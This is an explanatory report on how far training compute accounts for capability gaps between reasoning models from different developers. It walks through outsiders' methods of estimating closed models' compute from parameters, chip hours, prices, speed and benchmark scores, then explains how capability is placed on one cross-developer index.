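# Training compute and capability in reasoning models from different developers

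## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning models are large language models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other companies train them, and their models differ in capability. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and it is enormous for these models. For years, a developer who used more compute could expect a better model. Researchers now disagree about how much of the difference in capability between developers' models is still due to training compute.

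This is hard to settle because the two leading models of late 2026 have similar scores. Anthropic's internal capability index, which pools many tests into one number, puts its own Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released on December 4. The three-point gap is small on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, also ranks the two models first and second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

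So the models are close in capability, but neither company has published a compute figure for either. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, without listing which. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the two companies reached similar capability with similar compute, or whether one needed several times as much.

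### Operations, parameters and tokens

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model, and distinguishes it from a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would take about a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice it would take longer, since real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed.

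A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a dataset of about 16 billion words that came to 23 billion tokens, so a token there was about seven tenths of a word. They also worked out the cost of training on one token. Passing it forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Multiplying up:

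training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens would take the same amount, but it would take less compute to run and probably would not be equally good. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any given token, so only these active parameters count in the calculation.

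### From pretraining to a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text kept out of training, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

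In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that has to pass its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. A reasoning model is one trained with a lot of RL on problems that reward long, careful working.

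During RL, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from solving 10% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, to solving 71% after 8,000 steps. The RL used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, according to a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. By 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Counting only pretraining can now miss a large part of the total. Even a count of all stages normally covers only the final training run, meaning the pretraining and later training that produced the released model. It excludes experiments, failed runs and the training of any helper models.

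A reasoning model goes on using compute after training, every time it answers. Each token of reasoning costs another pass through the network, and a longer chain of reasoning leaves room to try an approach, check it and start again. The number of tokens that a model may spend on a task is its thinking budget. Developers offer the same model at several effort levels, so a benchmark score belongs to a model at a particular setting. Equal scores need not mean equal spending, either. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort, with an average task costing $3.26 on Astra and $7.63 on Fable. (Prices are only a rough guide to tokens, since the companies charge different rates.)

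The effects of training and thinking budget are also hard to separate. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI guesses was o1's base model, scored 48%. Extra training and longer answers both contributed to the increase, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

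### The scaling law and its one recipe

The belief that compute explains capability owes much to an experiment from 2020. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss falls as a power of the compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But the loss fell so smoothly that a developer could forecast how much a larger run would lower it. Later work changed the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that nobody has settled why the loss should follow a power law.

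The formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget and has enough data. It also assumes a single recipe. The models behind it were all Transformers, the standard network design for language models. They shared one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one dataset, WebText2, made of web pages linked and upvoted on Reddit. Within that recipe, little besides scale affected the loss. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely moved it. The researchers also stated that the value of C₀ depends on the vocabulary and tokenizer, and so has no fundamental meaning.

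Rival developers train on different text with different tokenizers and network designs, so each has its own C₀ and perhaps its own exponent. Knowing that one developer used twice as much compute as another therefore doesn't establish whose model has the lower loss.

Reasoning models add another difficulty because the formula predicts pretraining loss, and RL comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL.

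### Turning better methods into compute

Researchers get round the problem of different recipes, partly, by expressing a better method as an amount of compute. Suppose a new method reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP the same loss that the old method reaches with 3 × 10²⁵. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, and the run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the formula, C becomes g × C, where g is the gain:

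L = (C₀ / (g × C))^0.050

With the 2020 exponent, a gain of 3 lowers the loss by about 5%, which is what tripling the compute would have done.

The same arithmetic can also show how much less compute a fixed capability needs as methods improve. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since then reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3. A new model at Fable 5.0's level would then need only 10²⁶ FLOP. Both inputs are Nesov's guesses, but most arguments about effective compute reason this way.

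A gain is always relative to an older method and a measure of success. For improvements made after pretraining, the gain can be expressed as how much more pretraining would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount, since loss is not a suitable measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. Sometimes the conversion hardly works. For example, Epoch AI judges that spending o1's extra training compute on more pretraining for GPT-4o would barely have changed the scores. A single value of g can also hide differences between tasks, since a method may help a great deal with mathematics and very little with recalling facts.

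For a closed model, outsiders usually infer the gain from better methods from the model's capability, so effective compute explains capability more or less by definition. The substantive question is how effective compute divides between the amount of compute and the efficiency of the methods. If one developer is ahead by a factor of 9 in effective compute, it may have used nine times as much compute with equally efficient methods, the same amount with methods nine times as efficient, or three times as much with methods three times as efficient.

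### Where a gap can come from

A difference in score between two developers' models can have several origins, and usually more than one is at work.

- Pretraining compute. One developer may simply have spent more operations on learning to predict text.
- The split of that compute between parameters and tokens. Developers often overtrain, which means using a smaller model and more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the money, because a small model is cheaper to run.
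- RL compute, which can differ between two models built on the same pretrained base.
- Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the training compute. The teacher's own training does not appear in the student's count.
- Better methods and data. These include network design, the filtering of text, the tasks for RL and the reward models that grade the attempts. Some of this costs compute too: generating artificial text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pretraining budget.
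- Thinking budget, and tools with it. A model that can run code or search the web scores higher on many tests with no extra training.
- Measurement. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so some of the three points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may come from the test setup. The choice of tests matters as well. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it on software engineering, as the title of Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* suggests.

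A FLOP count for the final training run includes the pretraining and RL operations. It excludes the training of any teacher model and the experiments that led to better methods, even though a company with more chips can do more of both.

### Two rival claims

One side holds that advances in the most capable models still come from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study, attributes 80–90% of the performance differences among leading models to training compute.

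The opposing claim is that methods now matter more. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, argues in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that algorithms have improved so fast that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capability. An earlier model, xAI's Grok 4, is consistent with this claim. xAI pretrained it on more data than any model before it, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an unconfirmed suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. The amount of data is also only one factor in compute.

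The two claims do not quite contradict each other. The statistical study compares many models from many companies, while Kaplan describes growth over the past few years, using mainly Anthropic's own models as evidence. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments. A company could therefore lead because of its chips without having used the most compute on its final training run.

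The claims differ over pairs of models like Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If scale explains most of the frontier, two models three points apart should have taken broadly similar amounts of training compute. If methods explain most of it, one could have taken several times as much as the other without any sign of this in the scores. Checking this requires a compute figure for each model, which outsiders have to estimate if the developer doesn't publish one.

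## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

An outsider can work out a model's training compute with one multiplication if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. DeepSeek publishes both numbers, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither for their current models, so outsiders have to start from other information, such as how many chips the company had, what it charges per token, or how well the model scores on tests. All of these methods require assumptions, and some require many.

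DeepSeek-V3 is a good model to practise on because DeepSeek has released enough detail to estimate its compute in two ways. DeepSeek also trained it further to make its reasoning model, R1.

### Counting operations

The first route is the formula from the previous section, which researchers often call 6ND:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters (N) × training tokens (D)

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. So:

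6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The easiest mistake here is to use the model's total parameters instead of its active ones, which would make the compute estimate 18 times too high.

The 6 is itself an approximation. It covers the arithmetic done with the model's parameters but leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. That work grows with the length of the text. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while the rule gives 222 billion. Their figure would raise V3's pretraining compute to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compared with their figures for three other models, the rule is almost exactly right for Meta's Llama 405B, about 10% too high for Alibaba's Qwen 72B, and about 19% too low for the older DeepSeek-V2.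 Errors of that size hardly matter for judging whether one company used several times as much compute as another.

The rule can be further off for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, calculates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying all 213 million of the model's parameters by the number of training tokens and by six gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers. These tables hold nearly a third of the parameters, but the model only looks up values in them, which takes almost no arithmetic.

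A 6ND estimate also covers only the tokens counted in D. For V3, those are the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The estimate leaves out the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer documents and did some fine-tuning and RL. Those stages together took only about 4% of the total chip time, but the omission could be large for a model with heavy RL. Including the RL stage would require its own token count, which developers seldom publish.

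The method usually fails at the first step for closed models because outsiders lack the necessary inputs. To model the cost of serving frontier models in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, as a stand-in, and acknowledged that outsiders know little about the architecture of closed models.

### Counting chip time

The second route starts from the hardware:

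training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip hours, or 54 days on that cluster. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as otherwise similar. Its peak speed should therefore be about the same as the H100's, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips had run at that speed the whole time, they would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6ND estimate was 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the two methods agree if utilisation was roughly 35%.

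The 35% utilization rate was chosen to make the two estimates agree, so their agreement is informative only because that rate falls inside Epoch AI's normal range. Someone who knew only the chip hours and guessed 40% would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 17% more than the operation count.

For most models outsiders have to guess more than the utilisation. OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for "roughly 2500 V100-days", and Epoch AI had to assume both that the company used 16-bit numbers and that the chips ran at 30% of their peak. It prefers to count operations wherever it can, for this reason. In one sample of models that it used to study the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22. (The method does seem to work on average. In the same study, chip speed, chip numbers and training time multiplied together grew 4.3-fold a year, against 4.2-fold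 for recorded training compute.)

For a closed model, even the number of chips may be a rumour. Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. Nesov assumes the run lasted three months at 40% utilisation and gets 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run actually lasted half as long, the correct figure would be half as large, but the error would not be visible from the calculation.

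### Why the number format matters

V3 also shows a less obvious problem with estimates from chip time, which depend on the number format used in training. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8, which makes FP8 less precise but faster. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second, twice its BF16 speed. An estimate from chip time therefore doubles if the model trained in FP8 instead of BF16 and all else is equal.

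DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, using it for the large matrix multiplications but keeping several other parts, including attention and the output layer, in higher precision. A mixture like that has no single correct peak speed. Against the FP8 peak, V3's utilisation was only about 17%, well below the usual 30–50%. An outsider who read that V3 trained in FP8 and assumed utilisation in the usual range would have estimated 5.8 to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the low end is about 1.8 times the figure from counting operations.

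Part of the reason is that FP8 did not fully double the speed. The H800 keeps too few digits when it adds up FP8 products, so DeepSeek had to keep moving partial sums to another part of the chip that could add them more precisely. V3 also spreads its experts over many machines, so during training up to 20 of each chip's processor blocks handled only communication.

The number format also affects what a FLOP figure means. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. That seems fair as a measure of how much the model gained from training, since DeepSeek found in trials on two smaller models that training in FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25%. But it is misleading as a measure of hardware use, because 10²⁶ operations on an H100 take up to twice as much chip time in BF16 as in FP8. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so a wrong guess about the format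 could throw off the estimate for a model trained on them by more than all the uncertainty about utilisation.

### Working back from prices

A closed model does have one public number that depends on its size, which is its price. Reading one token of input takes about two operations per active parameter, so a bigger model costs more to run. To get from there to training compute takes five steps:

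1. Take the price of a million input tokens and remove the company's profit margin, to get the cost of serving them.
2. Divide by the cost of a chip hour, to get the chip time used.
3. Multiply by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, to get the number of operations. Divide by two million to get the active parameters.
4. Multiply the active parameters by an assumed number of training tokens per parameter, to get the training tokens.
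5. Apply 6ND.

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that serving those tokens costs 60 cents, that chips cost $2 an hour (the rate DeepSeek used for its H800s), and that they run at 60% of an H100's peak FP8 speed. Sixty cents then buys 18 minutes of chip time, enough for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the model would have about 650 billion active parameters. At 120 training tokens per parameter, it would have trained on 78 trillion tokens, using 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

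The answer looks precise, but the chain is very sensitive to its early links. Because step 4 makes the number of tokens proportional to the number of parameters, the compute rises with the square of the model's size:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)²

If the serving cost is $1.20 instead of 60 cents, the model is twice as large and its training compute is four times as large. Those costs correspond to profit margins of 76% and 88%, and outsiders don't know Anthropic's margins nearly that accurately.

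Utilisation has the same squared effect. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's own deployment of V3 and R1, in which each H800 processes up to 4,026 new input tokens a second. The raw figure is more than twice that, but it includes text that the system had already processed and stored. At two operations per token for each of 37 billion parameters, this comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 15% of the FP8 peak. Replacing the 60% in the example above with 15% lowers the estimate of active parameters from 650 billion to about 160 billion, and the estimate of training compute from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's figure may be a poor guide to Anthropic, which has different chips and a different model. The calculation also leaves out attention, so actual utilisation was higher than 15%. Even so, 60% seems hard to justify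 as the default.

Outsiders also have to guess the number of training tokens per parameter, and they can check that guess against DeepSeek-V3. For mixture-of-experts models, Nesov assumes that developers pick the ratio that gives the best model for the compute, which would be 120 tokens per active parameter for a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and 240 for a model with thirty times as many. V3 has 18 times as many, so its ratio should lie between those two, but DeepSeek used 400. Someone who knew V3's active parameter count and guessed the tokens this way would have estimated its compute at 1.0 to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the real figure was 3.3 × 10²⁴.

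Overtraining increases a model's training compute without changing its size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size, though Llama 3 took far more compute to train. Outsiders could not have detected that difference from the models' prices.

### Working back from speed

Some outsiders use a model's speed as well as its price. Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that to produce each new piece of output, the chips have to read all the model's weights from memory, not just the active ones, plus the stored record of every conversation in progress. A model that produces output quickly therefore can't be too large for its hardware.

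The maximum size of a model that can run at a given speed depends mostly on the hardware. Nesov calculated the largest model that could write up to 80 tokens a second with weights stored in 4 bits each. The limit was 1.3 trillion total parameters on H100 servers and 20 trillion on a rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. An outsider therefore needs to know which chips are serving a model to infer much about its size from its speed. Even then, the result is only an upper limit on total parameters, while training compute depends on active parameters.

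The calculation can also start with a known model and estimate its speed on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues estimated a theoretical ceiling for V3 of 67 tokens a second with ordinary network links between the chips, and about 1,200 with the much faster links of a GB200 rack. Software can also change the speed without changing the model's size. DeepSeek made V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast by having it predict one token ahead and then check the prediction.

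### A test on Claude Opus 4

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which provided an unusual test of this kind of reasoning. Nesov had earlier published an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series, and revised it within a day or so in the LessWrong thread started by backslashN. Both estimates are one analyst's reasoning, and Anthropic has confirmed neither.

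Nesov's original estimate was based on hardware and checked against price. Nesov assumed that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4 on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Over three months, in FP8 and at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 120 tokens per parameter, the best use of that much compute is a model with about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov then compared the cost of serving such a model with Anthropic's prices and outsiders' beliefs about the company's profit margins. The figures were consistent if the chips serving the model ran at 60–70% utilisation.

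Anthropic's statement does not mention Opus 4. Nesov pointed out that the word "most" means the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But some Opus models probably used less, and Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were the most likely. That meant finding out which assumptions had been wrong.

Nesov first considered cutting the compute by a factor of four and leaving the ratio of tokens to parameters alone. The model would then be half as large, and half as expensive to serve. At Anthropic's prices this would imply a higher profit margin than the evidence supported, unless the serving chips ran at only about 30% utilisation. Nesov settled on a mixture of smaller changes:

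| Assumption about Opus 4 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilisation when serving | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens (by multiplication) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (by 6ND) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

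The changes are consistent with each other. Switching to BF16 halves the number of operations each chip performs in three months, and using half as many chips halves the total again, which accounts for the factor of four. On the other side of the calculation, the smaller model and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters each account for about a factor of two. Lower utilisation in serving offsets most of the effect of the smaller size, so the profit margin comes out about right.

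The new estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement because Nesov chose the assumptions to fit it. Other assumptions would fit too: a model with 325 billion active parameters and the old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter needs almost the same compute, 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The revised estimate also covers only pretraining, whereas backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes RL and other later training. That leaves about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that training before Opus 4 would exceed the threshold.

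More worryingly, if the new figure is right, the earlier estimate was wrong by a factor of four and still passed its check against prices and margins. The check would have missed the error because it relied on an assumption about utilisation that could vary widely and that nobody outside Anthropic could test.

Nesov also lowered the estimates for models other than Opus. Nesov's earlier post had linked Mythos 5 to a pretraining run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the December comment uses a working figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, which Nesov treats together with Mythos. The guess for Anthropic's next large model also fell by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These estimates share assumptions about chips and number formats, so they tend to be wrong together. The ratio between two models from the same company may therefore be more reliable than either figure. This helps less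 when comparing models from different companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic may use different chips and number formats.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When outsiders know nothing useful about a model's hardware, size or training data, they can still estimate its compute from its performance. Epoch AI does this by collecting many benchmark scores for models with known compute and fitting an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. The curve flattens at both ends because a score can't go below zero or above 100%. Epoch AI then uses each curve to find the compute that matches a closed model's score. If known models that score 70% on a test used about 10²⁵ FLOP, it estimates that a closed model with the same score used about that much too. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks, checks how well the curves predict scores that it left out of the fit, and adds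 whatever it knows about the developer's chips.

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores assumes that its developer turns compute into scores about as efficiently as developers whose compute is known. Epoch AI tries to make this assumption more reasonable by choosing similar models for comparison. For leading models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The assumption can't hold for every developer, and the method overestimates compute for more efficient developers and underestimates it for less efficient ones. If a company's methods are three times as efficient as the rest of the industry's, its model scores as well as models trained with three times the compute, so the estimate is three times the compute it really used.

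Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores can't show how much of the difference between developers is due to compute. A study that used them would be comparing scores with figures derived from those same scores, so it would find that compute explains the scores very well. Epoch AI advises analysts to leave imputed figures out of any study of benchmarks and compute. Its database records how it made each estimate, so analysts can identify the imputed ones and exclude them.

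Estimating training compute from benchmark scores is even less reliable for reasoning models. The same trained model can score differently at each thinking budget, so the method can give several estimates of its training compute. A curve fitted to older models would also attribute much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to a larger pretraining run, though their pretraining losses were about the same.

### How sure Epoch AI is

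Many studies of training compute rely on Epoch AI's database, which gives every record with an estimate one of three grades. With 90% probability, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for records graded "Confident", a factor of 10 for "Likely", and a factor of about 31 for "Speculative". The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute estimate can be more certain than the grade suggests.

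Epoch AI still rates a compute estimate as Confident when it is calculated from chip hours and a guessed utilisation. An unreported number format can lower the rating to Likely. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip, whose estimate could be off by a factor of four because the number format is unknown. The estimate for GPT-4 is rated Speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

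The intervals are wider when comparing two models. If two records are both graded Likely, and their errors are independent and lognormal (as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it), the 90% interval for the ratio between them spans a factor of about 26 in each direction. For two records graded Confident, the best grade, the factor is still nearly 5, so if one estimate is five times the other, the interval only just excludes the possibility that the two models used equal compute.

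Other researchers sometimes drop these grades when they use the data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass legal compute thresholds, based on 296 records from the database. It takes GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024 and enters its compute as a single number, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although it treats several other inputs as uncertain. It also allows for the database including only notable models.

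Other models have no compute estimate. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023 and had compute values for 44 of them. The newest closed models are among the hardest to estimate. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released flagship models since Grok 4, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Epoch AI had not given any of them an estimate above Grok 4's. This may be because the later models used less compute, or because nobody outside the companies has enough information to say that they used more.

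### How large the errors really are

When a developer publishes a model's active parameter count and number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate its training compute to within about 25% by counting operations, judging by the four models for which Zhao and colleagues did the calculation. The estimate excludes compute used for RL or other later training.

An estimate of training compute from published chip hours should be accurate to within about a third if the number format is known and utilisation is assumed to be 40%, the middle of the normal range. If the format is unknown, or mixed as in DeepSeek-V3, an error of up to a factor of two is more realistic. When the number of chips and the length of the run are only rumoured, the error could be as large as Epoch AI's factor of 31, although an estimate based on a well-sourced report about a cluster should be more accurate.

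For estimates from price, a margin of error of a factor of ten in either direction seems reasonable. Assuming 15% utilisation rather than 60% changes the estimated compute 16-fold by itself, and assuming 60 tokens per parameter rather than 400 changes it nearly sevenfold. The errors will often partly cancel, and a careful analyst can rule out the least plausible combinations. Even so, Nesov's careful estimate changed by a factor of four because of one sentence from Anthropic.

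The error in a benchmark estimate depends on how unusual the developer's methods are, which outsiders don't know. For example, according to research that Nesov cites, a mixture-of-experts model with eight times as many total as active parameters does as well as an ordinary model trained with three times the compute. With thirty times as many, it does as well as an ordinary model trained with six times the compute. A curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore overstate the compute of these models threefold and sixfold, even if their data and RL were the same.

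Two serious estimates of GPT-4o's training compute differ by a factor of about five. Kumar and Manning took a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Epoch AI's database, while Nesov estimates 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 32,000 H100s running in FP8 for three months. If OpenAI trained the model in BF16, Nesov's estimate would halve, but it would still be more than two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

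## How capability is put on one scale across developers

To judge whether training compute explains why one company's model is better than another's, researchers also have to measure how much better the model is, on a scale that works for every company. The main scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, is a modified copy of the ECI.

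### Why one benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A single benchmark can compare developers' models only for a while, because models improve until they get most of the tasks right. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and tier 4 holds the hardest. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers, so tier 4 was no harder for it than the rest.

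A benchmark like this separates the leading models for only a few months, after they all score near zero and before they all score near the top. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and their choices differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but has scores for only 1,324 of the about 6,800 possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models picked at random from such a collection may have hardly any benchmarks in common.

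Even on a shared test, a percentage point can represent different amounts of improvement. Going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of a model's errors, while going from 95% to 96% removes one in five. The second improvement is almost six times as large when measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Averaging raw percentages across benchmarks would treat the two as equal.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

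Ho and colleagues deal with these problems using a formula close to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. A shallow slope suggests a wide mix of easy and hard tasks.

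Here is a made-up example with two models and two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 140, slope 0.1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 160, slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 150) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 160) | 88% | 50% |

The models are 10 points apart in ability, but their scores differ by 15 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one.

The formula also works backwards, from a score p to an ability:

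ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

Suppose a third model, C, has a result only on the hard benchmark, where it scores 80%. Its ability is then 160 + ln(4) / 0.2, or about 167. Comparing C's 80% with B's 88% on the easy benchmark would wrongly rank B above C.

The hard benchmark also gives a more precise estimate of model B's ability. If luck changed B's score by two percentage points, the estimate would shift by about 2 points on the easy benchmark but only 0.4 on the hard one. For this reason, Epoch AI's index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most information about a model, and little weight to scores near 0% or 100%.

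Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the abilities. They choose the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones (by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values). Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. In the example, if we fix A at 150 and B at 160, we can work out each benchmark's difficulty and slope from their two scores on it, and then place C from a single result.

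The formula depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 100 to all of them would leave its predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also change nothing. Two values therefore have to be fixed to set the scale, and Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 165 isn't "10% better" than one at 150.

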